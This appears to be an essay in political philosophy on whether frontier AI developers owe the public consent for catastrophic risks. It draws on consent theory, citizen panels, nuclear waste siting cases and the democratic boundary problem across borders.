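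Nor can a developer justify imposing the risk by promising compensation. Payment after the event works for car crashes, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories which judge a gamble only by people's prospects beforehand, as Frick's does, cannot explain why its victims deserve compensation afterwards. Nozick wanted society to compensate the people it stops from taking risks. In an example from the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), a protective agency may forbid people to enforce their own rights by force, because this endangers others, but must compensate those it stops. On the same grounds, a state that blocked a risky model might owe the developer something.

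The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has perhaps the most usable account of why driving is permissible even though it endangers others. Each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, accept the risk from each other's driving in exchange for being allowed to drive themselves. Frontier AI fits this pattern badly, since hardly anyone put at risk by OpenAI's models exposes OpenAI to a comparable danger. People would have to accept the risk in return for something else, such as medicines or cheaper services, and somebody would have to judge whether the terms were fair.

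Drivers and airlines expose strangers to a risk of death every day, and mostly wrong nobody. The premise that imposing a grave risk wrongs everyone who has not agreed to it is therefore too strong. A more plausible premise is that whoever imposes a grave, one-sided risk owes a justification to each person exposed. Asking people for their consent is the most direct way to provide that justification, but not the only way.

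### The taxi driver and the opening bridge

Häggström begins with a case in which it is easy to ask the people at risk. Three family members are in a taxi when the canal bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and in real life the passengers would decline.

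If each person has 40 years left to live, five minutes is about one four-millionth of what each stands to lose. Under the rule *p\** = *B*/*H*, they should therefore accept a risk of at most about one in four million. The driver is offering a risk about 40,000 times higher.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences each give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The passengers know the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new model. Both the possible harm and the possible benefit are far larger for AI. And the driver asks for the passengers' consent, while Altman has asked few or none of the people his decision would put at risk.

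That seems right about the failure to ask, and also about the unknown probability, if one accepts Häggström's view that developers must show before release that the risk is small. The argument from the size of the stakes is weaker, because under the simple rule only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, and AI may have a much better ratio than a five-minute saving. If advanced AI gave everyone the equivalent of one extra healthy year, against 40 they might lose, *p\** would be 1/40, or 2.5%. This is close to the 2% extinction risk from continued AI development that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept. But this calculation leaves out people not yet born, and it will not persuade anyone who refuses to trade extinction against benefits.

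Two more differences favour the developer somewhat. Refusing the jump would delay the family by only five minutes, but some patients might die if the public refused a model. Refusing also keeps the family safe, whereas a public that stopped OpenAI would still face the risk from its rivals. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, someone else will" among the likely motives of AI executives, but says that explaining reckless conduct does not excuse it.

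The taxi case alone cannot show that consent matters, because the jump would be a terrible bet even if the driver asked first. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and will die unless the taxi crosses at once. The jump might now be a good bet, but many people would still think the driver should give a say to the passengers who can answer. Consent therefore seems to matter in itself, at least when there are three people to ask and asking takes a few seconds.

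### Whether frontier AI puts everyone at risk

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, starts from many experts' warnings of a non-trivial chance that AI threatens humanity's existence. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25% in 2023. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double digits. These are judgements made without a record of past cases. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, and someone who rejects those assumptions can reasonably arrive at a far lower figure.

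However, a risk can be real given what people know, even if the danger later turns out not to have existed. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible. If risk depends on the evidence available at the time, as Smith believes, the project still risked everyone's life without asking more than a few people. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was probably unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for more research.

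Attributing the risk to a particular release is harder. One model may add little to the danger from all the others, and a developer can truthfully say so every time. Häggström replies that small risks accumulate. If every major release by every company carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them (0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49). Someone who agreed to a 2% risk from GPT-5 did not thereby agree to the same risk from GPT-6 and each new version of Claude and Gemini. Valid consent would have to cover the whole series, or somebody would have to keep a running total of the risk.

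The claim that AI imposes a catastrophic risk on everyone is accurate only for extinction or something close to it. An engineered disease or a long failure of the electricity grid could kill millions and spare most people, and the dead would probably come disproportionately from places with weak hospitals. The people most at risk would have a stronger complaint than the average member of the public, but a panel that mirrored the whole population would give them few seats.

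### Asking eight billion people

Patients can veto medical treatment by withholding consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this lets one person with no expertise overrule the experts. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes how informed consent spread from medicine, where it protects the patient's autonomy, to proposals for making technological risks legitimate.

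Hansson thinks that informed consent does not transfer to projects that put many people at risk, and Häggström adopts his argument. If everyone exposed to a project could veto it, hardly any large project would go ahead. Even if all but one person in a million agreed to a frontier model, about 8,000 people would still refuse, and any one of them could stop it. If the project can instead go ahead over some people's objections, those people have no right to opt out, and Hansson denies that this counts as informed consent, even if 99% of humanity votes in favour.

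Häggström rejects an individual veto because it would stop technological progress. But a veto that applied only to extinction risks would leave vaccines and most engineering alone, and might forbid little besides frontier AI and a few dangerous experiments. The dilemma is therefore less of a problem for extinction risks than for the kinds of projects Hansson had in mind, such as engineering and land use. Even so, one person could deny everyone else any benefits AI might bring, and it's hard to see why that person's wishes should outweigh those of eight billion others.

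Hansson also objects that asking people for consent lets them only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped shape the options. A panel that saw a model only when the developer was ready to release it would be in much the same position.

Using an AI product amounts at most to consent to the risks of using it, such as bad advice. A developer might argue that people who use its products have also agreed to the catastrophic risk, much as John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Conduct counts as agreement only if people know what others will take it to mean and can refuse without great hardship. Few people who ask a chatbot for a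 recipe think they are accepting a risk of extinction, and some use AI because an employer requires it. Someone who gives up chatbots also remains just as exposed to an AI catastrophe, as does someone who never used one.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing how to organise a society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi's choosers maximise expected utility, so they would accept a frontier model whenever *p* × *H* < *B*. Rawls's choosers make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls meant this rule for social institutions, but applied to extinction it would presumably forbid any avoidable risk. The thought experiment therefore leaves the original disagreement over *p\** unresolved. Not knowing one's position also makes less difference than usual, because extinction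 would put everyone in the same position. The encyclopedia's entry on risk expresses a more general doubt that such thought experiments help with the risks of existing societies.

The remaining option is collective authorisation, in which a legitimate public procedure makes a decision that binds people who never individually agreed, as with taxes and speed limits. Häggström also takes this position, giving up informed consent but insisting that the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That phrase is somewhat misleading, because a person who votes no and loses has not consented. The argument for panels can continue only if its opening premise also changes to the claim that a grave risk wrongs people unless they agree to it *or a legitimate procedure authorises it*. The argument is then no longer analogous to a patient's right to refuse surgery, and its defenders have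 to explain why a particular procedure is legitimate.

### Whether a panel can decide for everyone else

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known case against giving panels that power. In a talk, she objects that a "tiny few" would think and decide for everyone else, who could not hold them to account and could only "blindly defer". The talk is excerpted in *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), a hostile title that comes from a blog that favours sortition.

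Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines blind deference narrowly. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about AI and chooses a candidate with similar values does not. Lafont argues that outsiders who defer to a panel do so blindly unless it is unanimous, because they have no more reason to think that its majority shares their values than that its minority does.

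Choosing members who resemble the public would not help. Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, summarises the worry that members become much better informed than everyone else during the process, so outsiders may wonder whether the panel is still like them. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found in a survey that people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision when they saw its members as like themselves. Lafont notes that respondents also wanted enough members who shared the trait at stake in the decision, which suggests that being an ordinary citizen was not enough. A survey can measure whether people regard a panel as legitimate, but not whether it is.

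The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that deference to a panel is not blind if citizens have authorised the panel and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that people could also authorise a dictator on those terms, and nobody would call the result self-government. The comparison seems weak because a panel on AI risk, unlike a dictator, would have one task and a fixed term, under a law that the legislature could repeal. But the power to repeal would help much less once a panel has approved a model that turns out to be catastrophic.

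Robert Goodin, another political theorist, poses a harder problem for Lafont. Under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person the result they want more often than any other procedure. Lafont concedes that deferring to the majority for this reason would not be blind. But the same reason supports deferring to a well-drawn panel. If 90% of its members reach a conclusion, a person who has no idea what they would think after hearing the evidence has roughly a 90% chance of agreeing. If 52% do, the chance is barely better than even. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, who study public deliberation, likewise advise citizens to look more closely at a panel's reasons when it splits 52 to 48. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against narrow majorities and for people who know that their values are unusual. For example, someone who thinks that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction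 would have good reason to expect a typical panel to disagree.

Landemore's book *Open Democracy* (2020) defends panels with real power, but would let citizens outside the panel gather signatures to put forward their own proposals or send a decision to a referendum. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont by a supporter of sortition, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could examine a measure before it became law. Both remedies answer the complaint about accountability fairly well. They work for AI only if the developer has to wait before releasing a model, because a referendum held after a dangerous release comes too late.

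James Fishkin, who has run many deliberative polls, accepts that it would be better for everyone to deliberate. Since most people will not, Fishkin regards panels connected directly to government as the best available substitute. Lafont responds that handing decisions to a few people cannot bring a society closer to governing itself. Lafont supports panels mainly to help the public make up its own mind, for example by laying out the reasons on each side before a referendum. Panels could even make some decisions if that served the same purpose. In one scheme Lafont likes, citizens propose a measure and a panel decides whether it goes to parliament.

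### How often a random panel would get the public wrong

Suppose 55% of the public would approve a certain level of risk after hearing the evidence, and organisers draw a simple random panel of *n* people. The number who say yes follows a binomial distribution, with mean 0.55*n* and standard deviation √(*n* × 0.55 × 0.45). On a panel of 100, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation about 5, so there is about a 13% chance that a majority says no and a further 5% chance of a tie. On a panel of 350, the chance that a majority says no falls to about 3%.

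A panel can also wrongly approve a risk that most people would have refused. If only 45% of the public would say yes, a panel of 100 has the same 13% chance of making this error. For extinction this is surely the worse mistake. Organisers could require a two-thirds vote, which would cut the chance of wrongful approval to less than one in 10,000. But such a panel would hardly ever approve anything controversial. If 55% of the public favoured the risk, the panel would have about a 1% chance of reaching 67 votes.

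Real panels are not simple random samples. Balancing them by age, education and region reduces the error a little if those traits predict people's views on risk. Self-selection can have a larger effect. If people who agree to spend six weekends discussing AI are more alarmed by it than average, or more excited, the panel will be biased, and increasing its size from 100 to 350 will not reduce that bias.

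### Elections, referendums and legislatures as rivals

Bodies other than a panel could also authorise a risk on the public's behalf. Instead of a panel, Häggström asks for elections in which AI risk is "at the front and center of the campaigns" and voters know the subject well. Neither condition held when Häggström wrote. In an election every adult citizen can take part and choose a candidate with similar values, which is enough to avoid blind deference in Lafont's sense. But each vote also has to cover tax, war, health care and every other issue, so someone who chooses a candidate because of abortion has not expressed a view on what risk of extinction is acceptable.

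A referendum would put the question to everyone, separately from other issues. Sidley wants to put AI to a vote, but admits to having no idea what the ballot should ask. "Should the yearly risk of extinction from AI stay below one in a million?" would be clear, but few voters would have spent 25 hours on it beforehand, as members of the Snohomish assembly did. A referendum also would not secure the consent of the losing side, who would face the same risk as the winners. Lafont thinks that deferring to a majority of all citizens is as blind as deferring to a majority of a panel, and relies on courts and continued public argument to give the losers another chance. But neither could help them if the catastrophe happened.

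Legislatures can write the decision into law, enforce it and change it later, but they can also leave too much to specialists. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Chauncey Starr, an early analyst of technological risk, saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made the decisions as well as assessing the risks. A panel could help a legislature avoid this by telling it what level of risk informed citizens would accept. Legislators would still make the decision and be accountable for it.

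A panel with binding power would have to get that power from a legislature or a referendum. A jury's verdict binds a defendant because the law gives jurors the task of deciding, not because twelve jurors resemble the population. A panel's resemblance to the public and its time to study the evidence are reasons for a legislature to give it this power instead of a committee of officials.

Even if a panel can decide for the public, it does not follow that it should. Failing to get everyone's agreement might equally be a reason to forbid the risk or to leave the decision to Congress. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes affected members of the public among those who should work out how to define acceptable risk, but it names only developers, researchers and risk specialists to weigh competing aims in decisions such as deployment.

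The consent argument also supports a panel's refusal more strongly than its approval. If a panel refuses a model, people who wanted it lose benefits they did not yet have, though a patient who dies waiting for a drug loses everything. If it approves one, people who would have refused face a new risk of death that they cannot opt out of, which is what the consent requirement was meant to prevent.

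## Communities that agreed or refused to host nuclear waste

Several governments have asked towns to host spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and have let them refuse. The usual plan is to seal the fuel in metal containers and bury them several hundred metres down in a deep geological repository. Owens (2026), in *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle*, writes that engineers have mostly solved the technical problems but that politically acceptable sites are still hard to find.

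Consent-based siting tries to find sites for nuclear waste by asking communities to volunteer. Geologists then study the area in stages, beginning with existing maps and ending with years of drilling. The community receives money to hire its own experts, so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. It can withdraw during the study, but only up to a stated point. In England that point is a "test of public support", which must take place before the developer applies for permission to build.

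Lincolnshire County Council withdrew from the search, which left parts of west Cumbria as the only areas under consideration for a facility that could cost between £20 billion and £53 billion (Cooper, 2026, *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*). Cumbria's county council had ended an earlier search in 2013, although the borough of Copeland, where most of the waste is stored, had voted to continue.

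### Yucca Mountain and what replaced it

The United States began comparing several sites under a 1982 law. In 1987 Congress amended the law so that the Department of Energy could study only one of them, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada used its right to object in 2002, but the law let Congress override the objection by a simple majority, and Congress did so within months. Nevada continued to oppose the project, and the Obama administration halted it in 2010.

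The administration then set up the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which concluded that the 1987 approach had failed. Its *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012) argued that forcing a site on an unwilling state or community takes longer, costs more and is less likely to succeed. The government had promised to start collecting spent fuel from power companies by January 1998, and its failure to do so had already cost taxpayers billions of dollars in liabilities.

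The Commission wanted communities to volunteer and to be offered substantial incentives. It let each potential host define consent for itself, but thought a good gauge would be whether the state, any affected tribe and the local community were all willing to sign legally binding agreements with the operator. It suggested allowing 15 to 20 years to find, study and license a repository, and warned that trying to speed this up would probably make it take longer. Its evidence came from successful searches in New Mexico, Finland, France, Spain and Sweden. These cases show that consent can work, but not how often it does, because the Commission was looking for successes.

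Congress never rewrote the law. Utility Dive reports that Yucca Mountain is therefore still the legally designated repository, although Energy Secretary Chris Wright has made clear that it is not the solution. In March 2026 the Department of Energy ended a programme in which 12 organisations had held or attended more than 550 events on siting, according to *Latest Updates from the NE-8 Program*, a news page of the federal laboratory PNNL.

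The Department of Energy now offers states a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus", which would combine waste disposal with more attractive facilities, such as fuel factories and reactors. In *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), the Department promises up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs from a campus. Industry insiders told Bloomberg Government that the Department ultimately wants a state willing to store spent fuel permanently (*US Nuclear Pitch to States Complicated by Spent Fuel Storage Ask*, 2026).

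States had from January 28 to April 1 to reply, and 26 did. West Virginia was among those the Department advanced. *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026), a *Washington Post* report by Evan Halper reposted by nuclear-news, describes how the governor's energy office offered four sites without consulting residents or local officials. One was a flooded limestone quarry near Harpers Ferry, now popular for bungee jumping. "I thought it was a joke," said the president of the county commission. A local newspaper obtained the plan through a records request. The governor dismissed its report as "fake news", then withdrew the state days later.

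The Department says the programme is popular because it lets states and communities decide for themselves. West Virginia's easy exit supports that claim for states. But the people living near the quarry learned about the offer from a newspaper, although the Commission had wanted the local community to be a party to any agreement. On December 3, Patel (2026) reported in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* that three states would begin drafting host agreements, but it is still unclear how much say their towns will have.

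### Eurajoki and Östhammar

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives the host municipality an absolute veto. Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear utilities, investigated four possible sites in detail for a spent fuel repository and chose Eurajoki, a municipality of about 6,000 people on the west coast. In January 2000 Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour. The government approved the project that December, and parliament ratified the decision in 2001 by 159 to 3. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015, applied for an operating licence in 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024.

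Eurajoki held no local referendum, so 20 councillors gave its consent. They also had reasons to agree that few other places share. Eurajoki has had reactors since the 1970s and already stored their waste, and Posiva helped pay for a new home for the elderly.

In Sweden, the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, began its search with two municipalities in the far north that had no reactors. About 71% of voters in Storuman said no in a 1995 referendum, as did about 54% in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both. It then drilled at Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both had nuclear plants, and chose Östhammar in 2009. The two municipalities had agreed with SKB to share up to 2 billion kronor in development money. Three quarters would go to the one that was not chosen, because the other would get the jobs.

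Östhammar's council accepted the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020. It could have refused, although Swedish law lets the government override a refusal in exceptional cases where no better site exists. By then the council had seen the science tested in public. A national fund, financed by a levy on nuclear power, had paid for the municipality's own review and supported environmental groups that opposed the plan. In 2018 an environmental court had advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB produced better evidence that its copper containers would resist corrosion. The government approved the repository in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

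### Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit funded by the waste producers, invited communities to volunteer to host nuclear waste, and 22 came forward. By 2024 two areas were left, both in Ontario, and choosing either one required the agreement of a municipality and a First Nation.

The northern candidate was near Ignace, a small township that was the first to express interest, according to NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area*. About 77% of residents who took part in a local poll were in favour, and the council agreed in July 2024. In the south, the municipality of South Bruce held a referendum that October. According to Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project shifting focus to Saugeen Ojibway Nation* (2024), 51.2% voted yes, a margin of 78 votes. The Saugeen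 Ojibway Nation, whose agreement the southern site also needed, had not yet decided.

Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted yes in November, after more than a decade of study under what the Nation called a "Learn More Agreement". Ten days later the NWMO chose the northern site. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) said that members were deciding whether to move on to detailed study of the site, that the vote "does not signify approval of the project", and that it expected a rigorous regulatory process to follow. The NWMO nevertheless describes the members as having confirmed their willingness to host the repository.

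The difference matters more now that the federal government wants to speed up the process. In September 2026 it gave notice that it might designate the repository a project of national interest. *Designation of Nuclear Waste Management Organization’s Deep Geological Repository* (2026), a statement by We the Nuclear Free North, which opposes the repository, says that Indigenous leaders and other critics want a full independent review before any federal approval. If the designation shortens the review, the government will have changed the process after the Nation agreed to it.

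The nearby city of Dryden also objects. The American Nuclear Society's report *Canada* (2026) says that the city council voted to ask Ottawa to refuse the designation. The NWMO did not need Dryden's consent. It did seek consent from Ignace, which is some 40 kilometres from the site and will receive about C$170 million over the life of the project.

### What an offer of money did in Switzerland

Most of these communities stood to gain money, which raises the question of whether a paid yes is still consent. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied how an offer of payment affected support for a nuclear waste facility around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was the leading candidate for a store of low- and intermediate-level waste. Interviewers first asked 305 residents whether they would accept the facility if parliament decided to build it there. They then repeated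 the question, adding a yearly payment to every resident. The amount offered varied by respondent, from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person.

Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% when residents were offered payment. In a second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Acceptance was no higher for larger payments than for smaller ones. When interviewers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

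Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment "crowds out" public spirit. Somebody who would accept the waste because it has to go somewhere, and the village is the safest place, may feel that taking money turns a civic duty into a sale. Two other explanations fit the first result but fit the other results less well. People might have taken a large offer as a sign of a large danger, but few said so when asked. They might also have been holding out for more money, but a better offer won over only one of them.

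The survey has weaknesses because the money was hypothetical and people who hear the same question twice may react to the change itself. Wolfenschiessen later backed the real project, which came with substantial payments. The effect also does not appear everywhere. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that an offer of annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition, but support did not collapse either. The Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy.

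American politicians seem easier to persuade. In *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, Portuondo (2026) finds that the promise of new nuclear projects is weakening political resistance to the waste. West Virginia's governor was among those tempted, but lost interest after voters heard about the idea.

In the Swiss case, the final refusal came from voters across Nidwalden, the canton that contains Wolfenschiessen. They narrowly rejected the project in 1995 and rejected a scaled-down version in 2002. Parliament then passed a nuclear law that took the veto away from the cantons.

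### Which conditions a model release could meet

Consent in the better of these cases depended on five conditions. The people most at risk formed a bounded group, they could refuse, they had years to decide, they had independent advice, and the waste could go somewhere else. Frontier model releases now meet none of these conditions in full. Money and legislation could provide independent advice and some of the time needed to decide. A right to refuse would also need a law, and it would protect people less than it did in Malå. Extinction risks threaten everyone, so no measure could confine them to a bounded group.

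Even with nuclear waste, it was hard to decide which communities should have a say. Copeland and Wolfenschiessen agreed, but Cumbria and Nidwalden, the county and canton that contained them, refused. Ignace agreed, but nearby Dryden is trying to slow the project down. The places nearest a site tend to get the jobs and payments, so consulting a wider area brings in more people who worry about the site but don't benefit from it. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, while the wealth from a successful model would go first to its developer's shareholders and staff.

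A refusal also protected the community that made it, as in Malå, which voted no and has no repository. A public that refused one developer's model would not be protected from other developers' models. Whether it could withdraw its approval later depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though perhaps too late. But once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy.

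Decisions about where to put spent fuel can wait, because keeping it for another year in pools and casks at more than 70 American power plant sites is expensive but poses little danger to the public. Ignace took 14 years to go from expressing interest to agreeing, which is longer than OpenAI has existed. AI developers release new models several times a year. A law could require them to wait for citizens to decide, but a 14-year wait is hardly plausible.

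Independent advice is the easiest condition to meet. Sweden's levy on nuclear power funded both the project's critics and the municipality's own review. A levy on AI developers could fund critics and reviewers in the same way, provided the developers let them see the evidence. The condition about alternatives applies only partly to AI. A public that rejected one model might be offered a less capable one, or the same one a year later with better safeguards, but every version would expose the same people.

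Someone who thinks the pattern still carries over can answer that siting never had everybody's consent either. In Eurajoki, 20 councillors accepted the waste on behalf of 6,000 residents and their descendants, over the objections of seven colleagues. On this view, the procedure made that decision defensible, because Posiva had to ask for approval, answer questions for years, and stop if the council refused. That procedure doesn't require a small town. A national legislature could forbid releases without public approval, pay for independent advice, and have developers open a model to more users in stages, with a decision at each one. Skipping consent may not save time, since Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 to settle the matter quickly and the United States still has no repository for spent fuel.

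This is a good reply on procedure, and it would justify asking much more of developers than anyone asks now, but it doesn't show that relying on volunteers would work for AI. A country that needs one repository needs only one willing host, and the waste goes there. Suppose that 26 communities each have a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of one another. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9<sup>26</sup>, or about 94%, and the other 25 can refuse at no risk to themselves. If 26 countries each had the same independent 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one approval would also be about 94%, but the risk would fall on all 26 and on every country that nobody asked.

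## Whether one country's panel can accept a risk for the whole world

About 96% of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill live outside the United States. They could not serve on an American citizen panel, vote for the Congress that gave it power, or take that power away. Even if the lottery were fair and the evidence excellent, someone in Lagos could ask why 100 Americans get to decide how much danger Nigerians should live with. In 2026, Tech Policy Press published a broader version of this complaint, warning that institutions created only in Washington and its allied forums would leave everyone else to manage the consequences.

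### Voting on who may vote

Americans could not answer the Nigerian by holding a vote, because they would first have to decide whether Nigerians could take part, and a vote on that would raise the same question. A vote therefore cannot settle who is entitled to vote, which democratic theorists call the boundary problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes that very little had been written about it before the 1980s.

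Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), describes three proposed principles for who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone subject to it. The affinity principle, which has fewer supporters, includes people who share a nationality or a culture.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply, though it is attractive in cases such as factory smoke drifting over a border. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who can vote. If a town votes on whether to build a park or an incinerator, the decision harms people downwind only if the incinerator wins, so the town cannot know whether to give them a vote until the vote is over. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded that the principle makes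 sense only if it covers everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means almost everyone in the world for almost every decision. Where a world electorate is not feasible, Goodin would limit what a smaller one may do to outsiders, or have it compensate them.

Critics object that a principle this wide no longer draws any boundaries, though drawing them was its purpose. It also seems to give people votes on matters that nobody should vote on. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on it. And if an interest in the outcome entitles people to a vote, those with more at stake should presumably get more votes.

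These objections have less force when the risk is extinction. Everyone's life is at stake, so there is little reason to give some people more votes than others. The electorate is the same for every model, and the decision is not a private matter. People not yet born could take part only through proxies, which Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats as a separate problem. Goodin's option of compensation is no use after an extinction, so the remaining option is to limit what one country may do to the rest.

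Under the all-subjected principle, an American panel looks much more legitimate. A US law on model releases would bind developers in the United States but nobody in Lagos. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has extended the principle to foreigners whom a state's border guards keep out by force, but releasing a model doesn't coerce people in that way. A missile that hits a foreign city doesn't make its residents subject to the law of the country that fired it either, though they would still have a grievance. A defender of the principle can say that the missile violates their right not to be attacked, and that giving them a vote on where to aim it wouldn't remedy that.

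That reply protects the principle, but it doesn't help the American panel. As *Proximity Principle Adieu*, a chapter in the same volume as Valentini's, points out, both principles concern only who should vote, not which matters should be settled by voting. No national vote may be able to make it permissible to expose foreigners to a grave risk of death. So the American panel's approval doesn't answer the Nigerian's complaint on either view. If being affected earns a vote, Nigerians didn't get theirs, and even if it doesn't, they may have rights that Americans cannot vote away.

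### Refusing for others and accepting for others

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, David Miller argues that theorists have focused too narrowly on the constituency (the people entitled to take part) and should settle it together with the domain (where and to whom decisions apply) and the scope (which issues are on the agenda). An American panel on model releases would have a national constituency but, in effect, a worldwide domain. Reformers could widen the constituency to the whole world, or narrow the scope to decisions that Americans are entitled to make alone.

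Refusing a model looks like one of those decisions. A tenant needs nobody's permission to keep explosives out of an apartment block, but bringing them in is different because it endangers the neighbours. If an American panel refuses a model, Nigerians face no risk from it and can still try to build or buy another, but if the panel accepts it, they face a new risk they cannot escape.

The contrast weakens when refusing a model harms people in other countries. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Suppose an American panel, fearing human extinction, refuses a model that would save 100,000 lives by speeding up work on a much better vaccine. Counting expected deaths alone, refusal saves lives on balance only if the model's chance of killing all 8 billion people is above one in 80,000. Americans, who hardly ever die of malaria, might refuse at a far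 lower risk, and African parents would have no say in the decision.

Even so, refusing the model does not impose a risk on those parents, as approving a dangerous one would. Countries have some duty to help foreigners, but few people think this obliges them to risk their own destruction, and other governments could try to develop the vaccine in other ways. The panel may have decided selfishly or badly, but it did not need the parents' agreement to refuse. This defence fails if the refusing country also stops others from buying the chips they would need to build their own model. It fails more clearly if the country approves the model for use at home but withholds it abroad, because outsiders would then share the risk of catastrophe without getting any of the drugs.

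Refusing a release can also increase the danger to other countries. The model might have repaired flaws in the software that runs their power grids, or a less careful developer might take the lead. The panel could not then defend its refusal by saying it had left outsiders no worse off.

An American panel can accept a risk for Americans alone only if the risk stays in America. Letting a model run the electricity supply would put Canadians at risk too, because the North American grid crosses the border. The blackout that began in Ohio in 2003 also hit much of Ontario. If a risk crosses borders, an American panel's approval might still count as one among several. Canada needed agreement from both Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation for its waste repository, and neither could agree for the other. But requiring many approvals soon amounts to a ban. If a release needed approval from 26 countries,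 each with an independent 90% chance of giving it, all 26 would agree only about 6% of the time (0.9<sup>26</sup> ≈ 0.06).

A national panel could probably do more good by telling its government what to ask for in talks with other countries. It might say that Americans would accept a yearly risk of one in a million if China and Britain kept to the same limit. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that negotiators can get better terms if their public would plainly reject a weak deal, though this also makes the talks more likely to fail. In this role, the panel would claim no authority over foreigners, whose own governments would bargain for them. Some of those governments are unelected, so this solves the boundary problem no better than other diplomacy does.

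### What neighbours can already demand

Governments have rules for projects that could harm people across a border. The best known is the Espoo Convention, a 1991 European treaty whose list of hazardous projects includes nuclear reactors and stores for radioactive waste. A country planning a listed project that is likely to cause significant harm abroad must notify its neighbours no later than it informs its own public. It must give people in the affected area the same opportunity to comment as its own residents. The governments then discuss ways to reduce the harm and alternatives to the project, including not building it. The country must take the results into account and send its neighbours the final decision with reasons, but the neighbours cannot veto the project.

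This can achieve little, as Lithuania saw when Belarus built a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. In 2019 the treaty's members found that Belarus had broken its obligations, partly by failing to justify its choice of site, but Belarus started the plant the following year.

Argentina had a similar experience at the International Court of Justice, where it sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them. In 2010 the Court ruled that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform Argentina but let the mill keep running. The ruling also established that general international law requires an environmental assessment when a planned industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource.

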